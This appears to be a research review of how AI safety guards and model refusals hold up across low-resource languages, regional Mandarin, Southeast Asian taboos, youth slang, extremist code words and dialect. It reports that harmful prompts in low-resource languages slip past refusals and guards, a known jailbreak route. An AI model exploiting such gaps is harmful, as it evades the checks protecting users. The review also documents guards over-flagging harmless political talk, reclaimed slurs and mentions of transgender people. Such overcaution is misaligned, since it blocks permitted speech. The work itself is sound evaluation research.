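A model might seem safe in Javanese only because it cannot understand the request. Zhang and colleagues checked for this in the Grok family, using GPT-4.1 mini to find responses that were unrelated to the prompt or in which the model admitted not understanding the language. These made up 2.2% of responses in the three low-resource languages. The rate was 4.0% in Javanese, 0.7% in Bengali and 0.6% in English, where it probably reflects the checker's own errors. Excluding these responses changed the unsafe rates by less than one percentage point, and the English rate was still at least six points higher than the other three.

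But the audit counted every refusal as a genuine response, so a model that recognised only the word for "bomb" and refused would pass. Comparing refusals of harmful and harmless requests is a better test, because a model that refuses whatever it cannot read will refuse both.

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) compares what three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters understand and refuse in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages and 43.9% in six low-resource ones, including Swahili, Burmese and Yoruba. They refused only 9.8% of harmless prompts in the low-resource languages, so their refusals of harmful prompts in those languages were not just a reaction to unfamiliar text.

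The missing refusals don't prove a lack of understanding either. Aziz and colleagues averaged the models' internal activations for harmful and for harmless prompts in ten high-resource languages and took the difference as a "harmfulness direction". They scored prompts in the other languages by how far the activations lay along this direction. The scores separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC above 0.85 in most languages, including several where the models seldom refused. But harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower overall, and artificially strengthening the signal restored many of the refusals.

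The models had therefore detected something harmful without acting on it. Detecting harm takes less understanding than answering the request well, since the topic alone may show that a prompt is harmful. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) came to a similar conclusion about Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Harmful prompts in those languages mostly produced less than 10% of the refusal signal they produce in English, although the models appeared to encode the concepts. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) found that how well the signal transfers between languages depends on how well the model's safety training worked in the source language.

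The small open models lost half their refusals in low-resource languages, while many of the commercial models lost few or none. The two studies used different prompts and graders, but the difference is large enough that an operator should measure refusals on the model it runs.

### Independent tests of comprehension

Refusal is an ambiguous sign of comprehension, so comprehension needs its own tests. In the best-controlled one, *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, da Silva and Eicher (2026) gave five current models the same articles in 18 languages. The questions and answers stayed in English, so only the language of the articles changed. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the reference answer, the models scored 0.456 in English and averaged 0.078 lower (about 17%) across 16 other languages. The drop was 0.061 even in Portuguese, the high-resource comparison, so most of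 the average loss came simply from leaving English.

Swahili did slightly better than Portuguese. Ayacucho Quechua did worst, losing about 0.12, followed by Aymara and Fon. The articles are Jehovah's Witnesses publications, which human translators put into careful standard language, so the results may not hold for casual messages. The loss also depends on the questions, and was 0.152 for those that the publications' own editors wrote.

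*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) uses a harder task, in which a model translates an English text through four languages in turn, then back into English. Gemini 3 Flash preserved the meaning well enough to pass 97.0% of the time in chains of high-resource languages. Its pass rate was 78.5% in a chain of Swahili, Arabic, Hausa and Amharic, and 40.0% in one that included Quechua and Guarani. Gemma 4 31B, which had the next-best average on these two chains, passed 60.0% and 4.0% of the time.

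A model can fail this test and still read the languages fairly well, because errors build up over five translations and the model has to both read and write each language. Writing is harder. *ChiKhaPo* (2025), a vocabulary test covering more than 2,700 languages, found higher scores for understanding words than for producing them. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, the base of the larger gpt-oss-safeguard, passed only 1.5% of the time in the African chain. The guard built on it still did fairly well on Abdullahi and colleagues' African-language conversations, as long as the policy was in English.

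A model's English score is a poor predictor of its comprehension in other languages. *Testing Cross-Lingual Text Comprehension In LLMs Using Next Sentence Prediction* (2025) tested older models on identifying which sentence came next in a text. GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B scored 81.6% and 80.7% in English, but 76.0% and 59.4% in Hausa.

Models the size of a typical guard fall much further behind. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues, 2026) tested 121 models on Swahili spelling, grammar and vocabulary, with the questions in English. The strongest models scored above 90%. The best model under 10 billion parameters, Qwen3.5 9B, scored 51.9%, although it reached 91.7% on a similar test about English. Knowing grammar is different from understanding a threat, but the result suggests that a guard-sized model may know much less Swahili than a strong model it screens.

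### Where a guard's miss costs most

The rate of unsafe answers on MultiJail can replace u × (1 − r) in the earlier formula for harm that gets through, so the only other number needed is the guard's miss rate. Suppose a guard for Grok misses 5% of these requests in English and 50% in Bengali (both rates are invented). Then 1.1% of harmful requests end in a harmful answer in English (22.0% × 5%) and 6.2% in Bengali (12.3% × 50%). Grok alone is safer in Bengali, but with this guard it is safer in English. The guard's miss rate in Bengali would have to fall to about 9% to make the two languages equally safe.

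With a small open model, the guard and the model's own refusals can both weaken in the same language. In tests by Aziz and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B failed to refuse 16.5% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages and 67.5% in low-resource ones, so a guard would have about four times as many to catch. The model's answers may also be worse in low-resource languages, which limits the damage somewhat, but less so for larger models. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) rated the correctness of answers from 1 to 5. An 8-billion-parameter Llama averaged 2.67 in low-resource languages and 4.48 in English, while a 70-billion-parameter one averaged 4.01 and 4.80.

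Swahili is probably a more urgent case for guards than Quechua. Large models understand Swahili about as well as Portuguese, but several GPT models refuse less reliably in it than in English, and models the size of guards understand it far less well. In Quechua, even the strongest models still lose much of the meaning, which provides some accidental protection. GPT-4 had the same kind of protection in 2023, when *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* found that attacks in Hmong and Guarani succeeded less often than attacks in Zulu because more of the answers were unclear.

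## Local culture and regional usage

A guard can lack the knowledge to judge a message even when it can read every word. In a common Taiwanese scam, someone posing as a shop's customer service tells a buyer that an error has turned one payment into twelve instalments, and gives steps for cancelling them at a cash machine. Cash machines can't cancel instalments, and the steps send the buyer's money to the scammer. The wording is ordinary Mandarin, so a guard needs knowledge of the scam to flag it.

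Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of knowledge in *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard*, using 200 harmful prompts and 200 harmless ones that resemble them. Granite Guardian 3.3, an 8-billion-parameter guard from IBM, had an F1 of 0.18 on scams and 0.38 on illegal investment offers, but 0.86 on hate against social groups and 1.00 on political manipulation. The perfect score is surprising because Hsu and colleagues expected foreign guards to miss local political insults such as "Green Taliban". But some of the political prompts are easy to recognise without knowing the insult, such as one that also wishes death on whole families. The scams, by contrast, look like routine customer service. Each category has only about 33 harmful prompts, but the difference between scams and politics is far too large to be noise.

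### Separating culture from language

Researchers need the same local prompts in English to find out whether a guard lacks knowledge of the culture or of the language. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui et al., 2025) is such a test for Southeast Asia. It has 21,640 prompts and responses in English, Burmese, Indonesian, Malay, Tagalog, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese, all written or checked by native speakers. The prompts fall into three subsets.

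| Subset | Prompts | Origin | Harmful | Sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 4,800 | Three English safety tests, with native speakers editing machine translations | 58% | none |
| Everyday cultural | 6,020 | Pairs of safe and harmful prompts that native speakers wrote about local subjects | 50% | none |
| Taboo requests | 3,010 | Requests to encourage, explain or defend things people should not do in a given country | 22% | 52% |

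Tasawong and colleagues tested 20 models and four commercial moderation services. The average AUPRC (here out of 100) was lower in the Southeast Asian languages than in English, by 5.7 points on the general prompts, 6.1 on the everyday cultural ones and 5.4 on the taboo requests. The subject of the prompt made a much bigger difference. In English, the average was about 88 on the general prompts and 95 on the everyday cultural ones, but only 52 on the taboo requests.

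Local names and festivals cause guard classifiers little trouble when the intention is plain. Requests about local taboos are harder because their harm depends on a local rule. For example, Llama Guard 3 8B passed an English request for ways to violate Myanmar's alms-giving traditions, though the annotators called the request obviously harmful.

A guard can have a high AUPRC and still miss most harmful prompts at its usual cut-off. On everyday prompts about Thailand, written in English, Llama Guard 3 8B had an AUPRC of 93.0 but an F1 of only 48.7, with almost no false positives, which implies that it missed about two thirds of the harmful prompts. Tasawong and colleagues found that this guard's F1 across the benchmark was highest with a cut-off near 0.1, well below the usual 0.5, so part of the problem is easy to fix by lowering the cut-off.

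### How the labels affect the scores

The 36-point drop from general prompts to taboo requests overstates the systems' lack of cultural knowledge. Four annotators labelled each taboo request and each response to it as safe, sensitive or harmful. "Sensitive" means that the text might upset some people without being harmful, but Tasawong and colleagues also used the label when the annotators reached no clear majority. In a typical case, some Thai annotators considered criticism of Thailand's royal family safe and others considered it unsafe. The annotators agreed strongly on safe and harmful items but much less on sensitive ones.

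Most guards have only two labels, so Tasawong and colleagues counted sensitive prompts as safe. A guard therefore loses points when it gives a high score to a prompt the annotators disagreed about. Counting sensitive prompts as safe also leaves only 22% of the taboo requests harmful, compared with 58% of the general prompts. A smaller harmful share lowers AUPRC by itself, so guards would score lower on the taboo requests even if they understood both sets equally well.

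The paper's appendix gives results without the sensitive items for 22 of the 24 systems. Leaving those items out raises these systems' average on English taboo requests from 51 to 80. They average 94 on the everyday cultural prompts, which have nearly the same share of harmful items. The gap between the two subsets shrinks from 43 points to 14, and the smaller gap is probably a better estimate of how much missing cultural knowledge lowers scores. The drop from switching out of English grows to 9 points, so the effects of language and culture are closer in size than in the headline figures.

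Tasawong and colleagues object that sensitive cases are the main challenge in cultural safety, so removing them makes the test too easy. They are right that a guard ought to handle these cases well, ideally by giving them middling scores. The three systems they examined gave most such cases scores near 0 or 1. But a guard's AUPRC doesn't show whether it lacks knowledge of a taboo or labels a disputed case differently from the benchmark. Even the guards in *SEA-Guard* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2026), which were trained on Southeast Asian material, score only 58 to 62 on the taboo requests when the sensitive items are included.

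Tasawong and colleagues counted sensitive responses as harmful, reasoning that they go straight to the user, whereas a model can still answer a sensitive prompt carefully. Excluding sensitive items lowers Llama Guard 3 8B's score on English responses from 67.1 to 57.6, because the harmful share drops from 38% to about 9%, but raises its score on English prompts from 56.7 to 89.9.

Another complication is that the annotators treated a conflict with their country's traditions as harmful, while the policy given to the general-purpose models listed 14 hazards, such as violent crime and hate, but not taboos. A model could lose points for applying that policy correctly. Tasawong and colleagues checked this by telling three models to consider the norms of the country concerned. Gemma-SEA-LION, which its developers had trained on a large amount of Southeast Asian text, gained 3.5 points on taboo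 requests in English and 7.3 in local languages. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o got slightly worse, so the instruction seems to help only a model that already knows the local norms.

A model may also know a taboo but fail to apply it. *The "Knowledge-Behavior Gap" in Cultural Taboo Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) introduces a benchmark that tests knowledge and application separately. Some questions ask about a taboo directly, such as whether one can give a Chinese man a green hat. Others seem harmless but involve a taboo, which is closer to what a guard classifier screens.

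### Larger models in the same family

SEA-SafeguardBench tests several sizes of the same model family. The table compares Meta's guards with Gemma 3, a family of general-purpose models from Google. "Local" is the average over the seven Southeast Asian languages, and the taboo scores include the sensitive items.

| AUPRC for prompts | General, English | General, local | Everyday, English | Everyday, local | Taboo, English | Taboo, local |
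|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 90.1 | 81.6 | 91.8 | 86.4 | 45.7 | 33.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 93.9 | 90.4 | 97.3 | 95.7 | 56.7 | 47.4 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 92.6 | 84.6 | 94.6 | 84.7 | 46.0 | 32.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 89.5 | 86.7 | 96.8 | 94.2 | 59.5 | 51.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 89.3 | 87.5 | 98.0 | 97.0 | 65.8 | 65.3 |

On general English prompts, the larger Gemma is no better than the smaller one. On taboo requests, it is 6.3 points better in English and 14.2 points better in local languages, and it handles these requests about as well in local languages as in English. The 8B version of Llama Guard 3 also gains more on taboo requests in local languages, where it is 13.5 points better than the smaller version, compared with 3.8 points on general English prompts. An operator who compared two sizes using only an English safety test would miss most of the larger one's advantage.

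These leads do not depend on how the sensitive items are scored. Without those items, the larger Llama Guard 3 leads by 15 points on taboo requests in English and 18 in local languages. The larger Gemma's lead shrinks to 3 points in English but is still 10 in local languages.

The exception is Llama Guard 4 12B, the largest of the three Meta guards. It scores below Llama Guard 3 8B in every column and below the 1B version on everyday prompts and taboo requests in local languages. The problem is worst in Tamil and Burmese, where it flagged 45% and 36% of the harmless general prompts, while Llama Guard 3 8B flagged about 11% in each. Llama Guard 4 also belongs to a newer generation, so size isn't the only difference, but the results show that a newer and larger guard from the same developer can perform worse for a particular region.

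### Taiwanese Mandarin

Languages that a guard officially supports also vary by region. The word 媳婦, for instance, usually means "daughter-in-law" in Taiwan but often means "wife" in other Mandarin-speaking regions. *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026), a study from the research laboratories of the Taiwanese telecommunications company Chunghwa Telecom, measured the effect of such differences. It used real conversations with a Taiwanese chatbot and post titles from the Gossiping board of PTT, a large Taiwanese online forum. Its test set has 665 prompts, 133 of them unsafe.

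Llama Guard 3 8B missed 58 (43.6%) of the unsafe prompts. About 69% of these misses were in a local format called 問卦, or "gossip question", which forum users usually write to invite insults or express hostility indirectly rather than to get information. One missed prompt was a question about how many more years it will take for gay people to die out now that they can marry. Chu and colleagues' annotators recognised this literal question about time as a wish for the group to disappear.

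Qwen3Guard 8B was more likely to make the opposite error and flag safe prompts. It can label a prompt safe, controversial or unsafe, and its strict mode treats controversial prompts as unsafe. In that mode it flagged 21 of the 532 safe prompts, 18 of them about politics. One asked the model to play Taiwan's president and give a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine and what it might mean for the Taiwan Strait. Such topics are sensitive in some Mandarin-speaking regions but part of ordinary conversation in Taiwan.

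Chu and colleagues then trained Llama Guard 3 8B further on 16,267 Taiwanese prompts, 7.2% of them unsafe, to make TWGuard. They trained another version on 1,078 prompts, about half of them unsafe.

| | Llama Guard 3 8B | TWGuard | Version with 1,078 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.564 | 0.940 | 0.977 |
| False-positive rate | 0.026 | 0.002 | 0.017 |
| F1 | 0.676 | 0.965 | 0.956 |
| AUPRC | 0.654 | 0.970 | 0.952 |

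TWGuard missed 8 unsafe prompts, down from 58, and wrongly flagged one safe prompt, down from 14. AUPRC rose by almost half, so the training did more than shift the guard's cut-off. TWGuard also beat Qwen3Guard, whose developers trained it on roughly 107,000 Mandarin prompts from no particular region.

### Whether the gain would carry over

The test prompts came from the same pool as the training data, so they share its sources and labelling rules. Of the 1,302 unsafe prompts in the pool, 621 came from PTT and only 48 from real chatbot users. Chu and colleagues produced the other 633 by using a language model with its safety training removed to rewrite safe chatbot prompts as unsafe ones, and annotators then checked the results. If the test set has the same mix, only about five of its 133 unsafe prompts came from real chatbot users.

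Memorised near-duplicates can't explain most of TWGuard's gain. The language model wrote three versions of each starting prompt, so near-duplicates may have ended up in both the training and the test data, which could have made the test too easy. But the smaller version of TWGuard, which was trained on none of the rewritten prompts, still caught 97.7% of the unsafe test prompts.

Chu and colleagues' prompt selection is harder to rule out as an explanation. Two commercial moderation services scored all the original prompts, and the annotators labelled only a selection based on those scores. The safe prompts came from those with low toxicity scores. An unsafe prompt obscure enough for both services to miss would probably never have reached the annotators, and the test probably contains few harmless prompts that sound toxic. TWGuard might therefore miss more harm in real use than in the test,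 and its false-positive rate in real use is probably higher than the 0.2% measured.

The 69% figure for gossip questions also depends on the sources, because the format is typical of PTT, the forum that supplied nearly half of the unsafe prompts. Still, the format seems hard for the guard. About 63 of the unsafe test prompts probably came from PTT, and the guard missed about 40 gossip questions. If only PTT prompts use the format, the guard missed at least about 60% of the gossip questions, compared with about a quarter or less of the other unsafe prompts.

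Some of the improvement may have little to do with Taiwan. On ToxicChat, the set of English chatbot conversations, TWGuard had an F1 of 0.645, compared with 0.538 for Llama Guard 3 8B. Qwen3Guard's developers reported the second figure, and their set-up may have differed. But if the gain is real, training on Taiwanese prompts also improved the guard's handling of informal, ambiguous prompts in general.

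Only about 535 unsafe examples were needed to raise recall this much. Hsu and colleagues argue that fine-tuning mostly teaches a guard where to draw the line between safe and unsafe, and can't easily add cultural knowledge that its base model lacks. They compared two general-purpose models on a prompt that mocks someone as "very Hakka" for haggling over a small sum. The Granite model treated "Hakka" as a neutral name for an ethnic group. Breeze 2, which had been trained on much more Traditional Chinese text, recognised the stereotype that Hakka people are stingy.

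If Hsu and colleagues are right, Llama Guard 3 probably already understood much of the Taiwanese text but had never learned to label it. Two examples are weak evidence for a general rule about fine-tuning, though. Testing TWGuard on the 400 prompts from Hsu and colleagues would help settle the question, because the prompts include scams and come from a different team, but neither paper reports such a test. Chu and colleagues say they had no second dataset to use.

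### Whose norms a guard should apply

Qwen3Guard's political false positives are errors only by Taiwanese standards. A guard can learn what 媳婦 means to a Taiwanese reader, but whether it should block a political prompt depends on which standards it applies. Chu and colleagues suggest that prompts about same-sex marriage, which has been legal in Taiwan since 2019, may deserve different labels in Taiwan and in Singapore, although both have many Mandarin speakers. They collected no labels from Singapore, so it is unknown how often labels from the two places would differ.

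Chu and colleagues want regions to set their own safety standards instead of accepting those of dominant languages. The case for this is strongest where people in a region largely agree and outsiders lack the relevant knowledge, as with the cash-machine scam. It is weaker where a local standard restricts what people can argue. For example, SEA-SafeguardBench annotators labelled a request for a blog post saying it is acceptable to criticise Buddhism in Myanmar as obviously harmful. In many countries that would be an ordinary opinion. A guard trained to match this label would block religious dissent, and the benchmark would score that as better cultural knowledge.

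A small group of annotators can't represent a whole country. Tasawong and colleagues hired 3 to 15 university students per language and decided each label on the taboo requests by majority vote. Older people or religious minorities might have voted differently.

The language of a prompt is also an unreliable sign of which norms apply. A Mandarin prompt may come from Taipei or Singapore, and an English question about a Thai temple may come from a Thai student or a tourist. Neighbouring countries can differ on a shared tradition. Tasawong and colleagues mention Songkran, the new-year festival, where a Buddhist bathing ritual takes place at the start in Myanmar but at the end in Thailand, so advice that is right in one country is inappropriate in the other. An operator usually knows which countries it serves, so it can choose rules by country more reliably than a guard can infer them from language.

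The law settles some cases. In Thailand, insulting the royal family has legal consequences, while criticising it is legal, though some people find it inappropriate. An operator there could have its guard block insults and let the screened model handle criticism.

Chu and colleagues similarly told their annotators that the guard should block clear safety risks and leave topics that are merely sensitive or controversial to the screened model. This makes sense because a guard can usually only block or allow, while a language model can explain several points of view, but it requires a screened model that handles such topics well. Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label gives the operator a similar choice. Treating prompts with that label as safe cut its false-positive rate on the Taiwanese test by about two thirds but lowered its F1 somewhat.

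A guard's verdict can also trigger a warning to the screened model instead of a block. Tasawong and colleagues added a warning to the model's instructions whenever Llama Guard 3 8B flagged a prompt. Without a guard, Gemma 3 27B gave safe responses to 91.5% of prompts and answered 79.2% without refusing. Blocking flagged prompts raised safe responses to 96.8% but cut answers to 61.8%. With the warning, Gemma gave safe responses to 94.7% of prompts and answered 69.3%.

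## Slang, dialect and coded terms

Usage also differs between groups within one country. *Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language* (Mehta and Giunchiglia, 2025) gives examples of young gamers using "let him cook" to praise a player who is winning or to mock one who is about to lose. The words are ordinary English, so the phrase contains no unfamiliar word that might signal a problem to a guard that has never learned it.

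### Why this vocabulary is hard to learn

The meaning of a message can depend on who is speaking to whom. *Harmless to You, Hurtful to Me!* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied messages that young people in China found hurtful. Teasing that sounds like a joke from a friend can be an insult from a stranger, and the participants rated hurtful messages as more dangerous when they came from family. Reclaimed slurs are a stronger case because the same sentence can express solidarity or contempt, depending on its author. A guard usually receives the text with no information about the author or the reader.

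Slang also changes quickly. Parents in Mehta and Giunchiglia's study recognised the meaning of 68% of young people's expressions overall, but only 31% of those less than three months old. Unless its developers keep updating it, a guard has a similar problem with slang that became popular after they collected its training data.

New words are easier to recognise when speakers build them from familiar parts. *IYKYK* (de Kock, Talat and colleagues, 2025) studied the vocabulary of two extremist forums. On the misogynist one, 570 of the 1,401 in-group words contained one of seven recurring parts, such as a common suffix. Language models recognised these words as in-group language more easily than the rest, but were no better at explaining what they meant.

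Cleaning the training data makes the problem worse. Developers often remove toxic text so that a model won't reproduce it, but de Kock and colleagues point out that this also removes text from which the model could learn extremist vocabulary. Filters can remove a community's harmless writing too. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) examines one word list that excludes any text containing a listed sexual term, whatever the context. Earlier work found that such lists remove writing by sex educators and queer people. The filtering probably affects small models more, since they tend to retain less of what appears only rarely in their training data.

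### Young people's language

Mehta (a middle-school student) and Giunchiglia collected 100 expressions from gaming, social media and video platforms. They tested 24 people aged 11 to 14, 18 parents, 12 professional moderators and four language models on what each expression means, how its meaning changes between platforms, and what harm it could cause.

| Correct answers | Basic meaning | Change with context | Possible harm |
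|---|---|---|---|
| Users aged 11 to 14 | 98% | 96% | 92% |
| Moderators | 72% | 45% | 38% |
| Parents | 68% | 42% | 35% |
| Claude | 68% | 56% | 42% |
| GPT-4 | 64% | 52% | 38% |
| Gemini | 62% | 49% | 36% |
| Llama 3 | 58% | 42% | 33% |

The models identified the basic meanings almost as well as the moderators did, and three of the four did better than them on context. But even the best model recognised the possible harm in fewer than half of the expressions, so a model can evidently identify a phrase's usual meaning without detecting its use in bullying.

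The young users' near-perfect scores are partly circular, because young users also supplied the interpretations used as the answer key. But the models had more help than a guard gets, because their prompts identified each expression as young people's language and included direct questions about safety concerns. A guard has to detect the expression in a message without those cues. Newer models can probably interpret more of these 100 phrases correctly, though young users have probably replaced some of them by now.

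Li and colleagues studied language that young people consider harmful but adults do not. They recruited 66 people aged 13 to 21, who contributed hurtful messages they had received and labelled posts from public datasets. The researchers kept only the items that adults had judged harmless, which left 5,092. They then tested whether classifiers could tell these items from posts that both age groups considered harmless.

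Perspective API, a toxicity classifier from Google, was right 44.0% of the time. Five small classifiers that Li and colleagues fine-tuned on the new data scored between 56.6% and 61.3%. Large language models with a simple prompt scored between 49.5% and 63.5%, with GPT-4o at 61.0%. These results are weak for both small and large models. One of the small classifiers scored 56.6% by calling almost everything toxic, so most of the others were only slightly better than a guard that flags every message.

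GPT-4o's accuracy rose to 67.7% when the prompt included details about the people involved, such as the reader's age and gender and who had sent the message. Most of the items it missed were short and indirect, such as "Actually, everyone knows whether you've worked hard or not." That sentence contains no slang, so knowing more slang wouldn't help. The participants also rated about 60% of the 5,092 items as low risk, so many of these misses are less serious than the word "toxic" suggests.

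Other misses come from the guard's rules. *YouthSafe* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested existing guards on real and synthetic conversations between young people and chatbots. F1 ranged from 0.09 for OpenAI's moderation service to 0.73 for Nvidia's Aegis. But the test counts risks that most guards' policies leave out, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, so a guard could fully understand such a conversation and correctly pass it under its own rules. A guard that Yu and colleagues fine-tuned on these risks reached 0.88.

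### What got through on Roblox

Roblox is an online gaming platform with many child users and an automatic chat filter that replaces forbidden text with hash marks. For *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, Kaushik, Hasan and colleagues (2026) recorded public chat in four popular games, on servers for players over 9 and over 13. They used software to read the chat from the screen and collected about 2 million messages from 105,214 users. The messages had already passed through the filter.

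The filter caught many isolated explicit words but missed harm that developed over several messages, each of which can look harmless by itself. In one conversation, one player said they wanted to meet, and the other gave clues to their location and asked for an address. In others, players asked a child's age before making sexual suggestions, or asked for an account on another app. Nobody can calculate the filter's miss rate from the recordings, because the total amount of harm in the full set is unknown and hash marks hide what the filter blocked. The recordings do show that serious harm reached children in ordinary words as well as in slang and altered spellings.

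Kaushik and colleagues also used these chats to compare language models of different sizes. Two annotators labelled 1,967 English conversations of 50 messages each and found 287 unsafe. With the same instructions and no examples, gpt-oss-120b caught 73% of the unsafe conversations and Mistral 7B caught 46%. Both wrongly flagged roughly a third of the safe ones, so the larger model's lead didn't come just from flagging more conversations.

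Adding examples to the prompt had opposite effects on the two models' errors. Mistral's recall rose to 86%, but it flagged nearly two thirds of the safe conversations. The larger model's recall stayed about the same, at 71%, and its false-positive rate fell to about a quarter. The examples seem mainly to have made Mistral flag more conversations.

The instructions probably caused some disputable flags. They classed mild swearing as unsafe and gave "talking about gay, lesbian, or any kind of sexuality" as an example of sexual content. A model that followed them would flag a teenager who mentioned being gay.

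### Coded language in extremist forums

De Kock and colleagues tested how well seven language models could identify in-group words from two forums, a misogynist one for self-described "incels" and a white-supremacist one. The models' answers were compared with those of experts, who had judged which of 3,050 candidate words from each forum were in-group terms. Llama 3.3 70B did best, with an F1 of 80.0 (out of 100) on the misogynist forum and 64.4 on the white-supremacist one. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same family.

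Recognising a word as in-group language is easier than knowing what it means. When the prompt explained only what in-group language is, Llama 3.3 correctly defined 44.7% of the misogynist forum's words. With fuller instructions and ten posts using each word, its accuracy rose to 90.3%. On the white-supremacist forum it reached only 73.5%, probably because that forum uses more acronyms and symbols, which are often hard to work out from context.

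Some of the errors would matter a great deal to a guard. In one translation, Llama 3.3 turned a term for suicide into "forming romantic relationships" and a phrase for committing mass murder into a description of emotional distress. Example posts can also mislead, as with one word that had both a coded and a literal meaning but was used literally in all ten posts. A guard screening a single message normally has no example posts, so its position is closer to the 44.7% condition.

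Extremists also use their slang to discuss harmless subjects, such as going to the gym. A guard that learned only which words are common on extremist forums would flag exercise advice written in that slang. It has to learn what the words mean and then judge the message.

A larger model isn't better on every measure. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) tested models on detecting coded language in Chinese online reviews, where the hidden message is usually a complaint rather than hate. DeepSeek V3.2 had the best F1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash the highest recall, but Qwen2.5 7B, one of the two small models tested, had the highest precision, meaning its flags were the most likely to be correct. That result is consistent with the model recognizing only the more obvious codes.

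### Dialect and reclaimed words

Early classifiers often mistook a community's ordinary speech for abuse. Sap, Card and colleagues found in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019) that classifiers labelled tweets by African Americans offensive up to twice as often as other tweets. When HateCheck appeared in 2021, the four systems its developers tested correctly classified only about 18% to 40% of its harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs. Drag queens often exchange mock insults. Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes reported in *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?* (2021) that Perspective API rated some drag queens' Twitter accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

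Newer systems still make these errors. Chance and Chang's audit of reclaimed slurs found little agreement between eight systems and community members. Agreement was highest on a slur for women and lowest on one for Black people, where nearly all the systems scored below chance and the highest kappa was 0.04.

Specialised guards were not consistently better or worse than general-purpose models. Llama Guard 3 and the general-purpose Llama model of the same size performed almost equally, while ShieldGemma did better than its base model and WildGuard did worse than its own. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a system that labelled every post reclaimed would have matched that accuracy. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model did better, and only after the prompt defined reclaimed and derogatory use.

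Part of the disagreement arises because the annotators labelled each post assuming that its author belonged to the group concerned, whereas Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard were given only the post. A cautious human moderator without that information might also have flagged some of these posts. But this doesn't justify WildGuard's results, because it flagged every reclaimed use, including any whose friendly intent was clear from the text.

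There is less evidence on dialect apart from slurs. Mehta and Giunchiglia report a 23% higher false-positive rate for expressions common among minority youth. If that is a relative increase, a rate of 10% would become 12.3%, a much smaller difference than the doubling in 2019. But the two figures come from different kinds of text, so comparing them doesn't establish that the problem has shrunk.

Stranisci and colleagues audited four filters that developers use to clean training data and three guards with about 8 billion parameters. They tested them on web sentences that mention people's gender or origin, and compared groups using only sentences that at least one filter had flagged.

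| Share flagged | Mentions of cisgender people | Mentions of transgender people |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual word list | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 43.6% | 68.3% |

Some of the sentences may really be harmful, so these aren't false-positive rates. The word list's result suggests that the two groups differ. Either the sentences about transgender people contain more sexual material, or the list includes words for transgender people. The same caution applies to the audit's most striking finding, that Llama Guard 3 flagged 95.9% of sentences mentioning Central Americans and 26.2% of those mentioning other regions. The word list flagged 99.3% of the Central American sentences, so nearly all of them contained a listed term.

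Human judgement is better evidence of over-flagging. Two linguistics students reviewed 500 of the sentences and would have kept 91.3% of the material that guards flagged. In one example, automated systems flagged a film review that praised the character of an African-American drag queen. The 91.3% probably overstates the usual error rate, since Stranisci and colleagues chose many of the sentences because the systems disagreed on them. The guards were also judging web text, although their developers had built them for conversations with a language model.

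### Why a few more false positives matter

Harmful messages are much rarer on most services than in most tests, so false positives matter more in use than they appear to in a test. *Moderating Harm* (2025) tested three large models on 5,080 comments from YouTube threads with a lot of abuse. Claude 3 Opus caught 72.0% of the harmful comments and wrongly flagged 2.2% of the harmless ones. Of the comments it flagged, 92% were harmful. These figures imply that about 26% of all the comments were harmful.

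The table applies Claude's rates to 100,000 messages and then doubles the false-positive rate to 4.4%, as might happen with a dialect the guard handles badly. The doubled rate and the two lower shares of harmful messages are hypothetical.

| Harmful share | Harmful messages caught | Wrong flags at 2.2% | Flags that are correct | Wrong flags at 4.4% | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
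| 26% | 18,720 | 1,628 | 92% | 3,256 | 85% |
| 1% | 720 | 2,178 | 25% | 4,356 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 72 | 2,198 | 3% | 4,396 | 2% |

At the test's share of harmful comments, doubling the false-positive rate lowers precision by only seven points, which is easy to overlook. When 1% of messages are harmful, the same doubling adds 2,178 wrong flags, three times the number of harmful messages the guard catches.

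If a guard wrongly blocks 2.2% of harmless messages and its errors are independent, someone who sends 50 harmless messages has a 67% chance of having at least one blocked. At 4.4%, the chance is 89%. On average, the guard would block about one of the 50 messages at the lower rate and about two at the higher rate. In practice, errors cluster on particular words, so someone who uses a reclaimed slur every day would have many more messages blocked than these averages suggest.

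Higher recall can also bring many more wrong flags for the same reason. Gemini 1.5 Pro caught 87.5% of the harmful YouTube comments, but its precision of 76.7% implies that it wrongly flagged about 9% of the harmless ones. If 1% of 100,000 messages were harmful, it would catch 155 more harmful messages than Claude and wrongly flag about 7,000 more harmless ones.

Precision was low in the Roblox comparison. About 15% of the labelled conversations were unsafe, and two thirds of those the best model flagged were safe, even with examples in its prompt. The researchers could tolerate this because they planned to check the flags by hand, but a filter that automatically blocked every flagged conversation would interrupt many harmless games.

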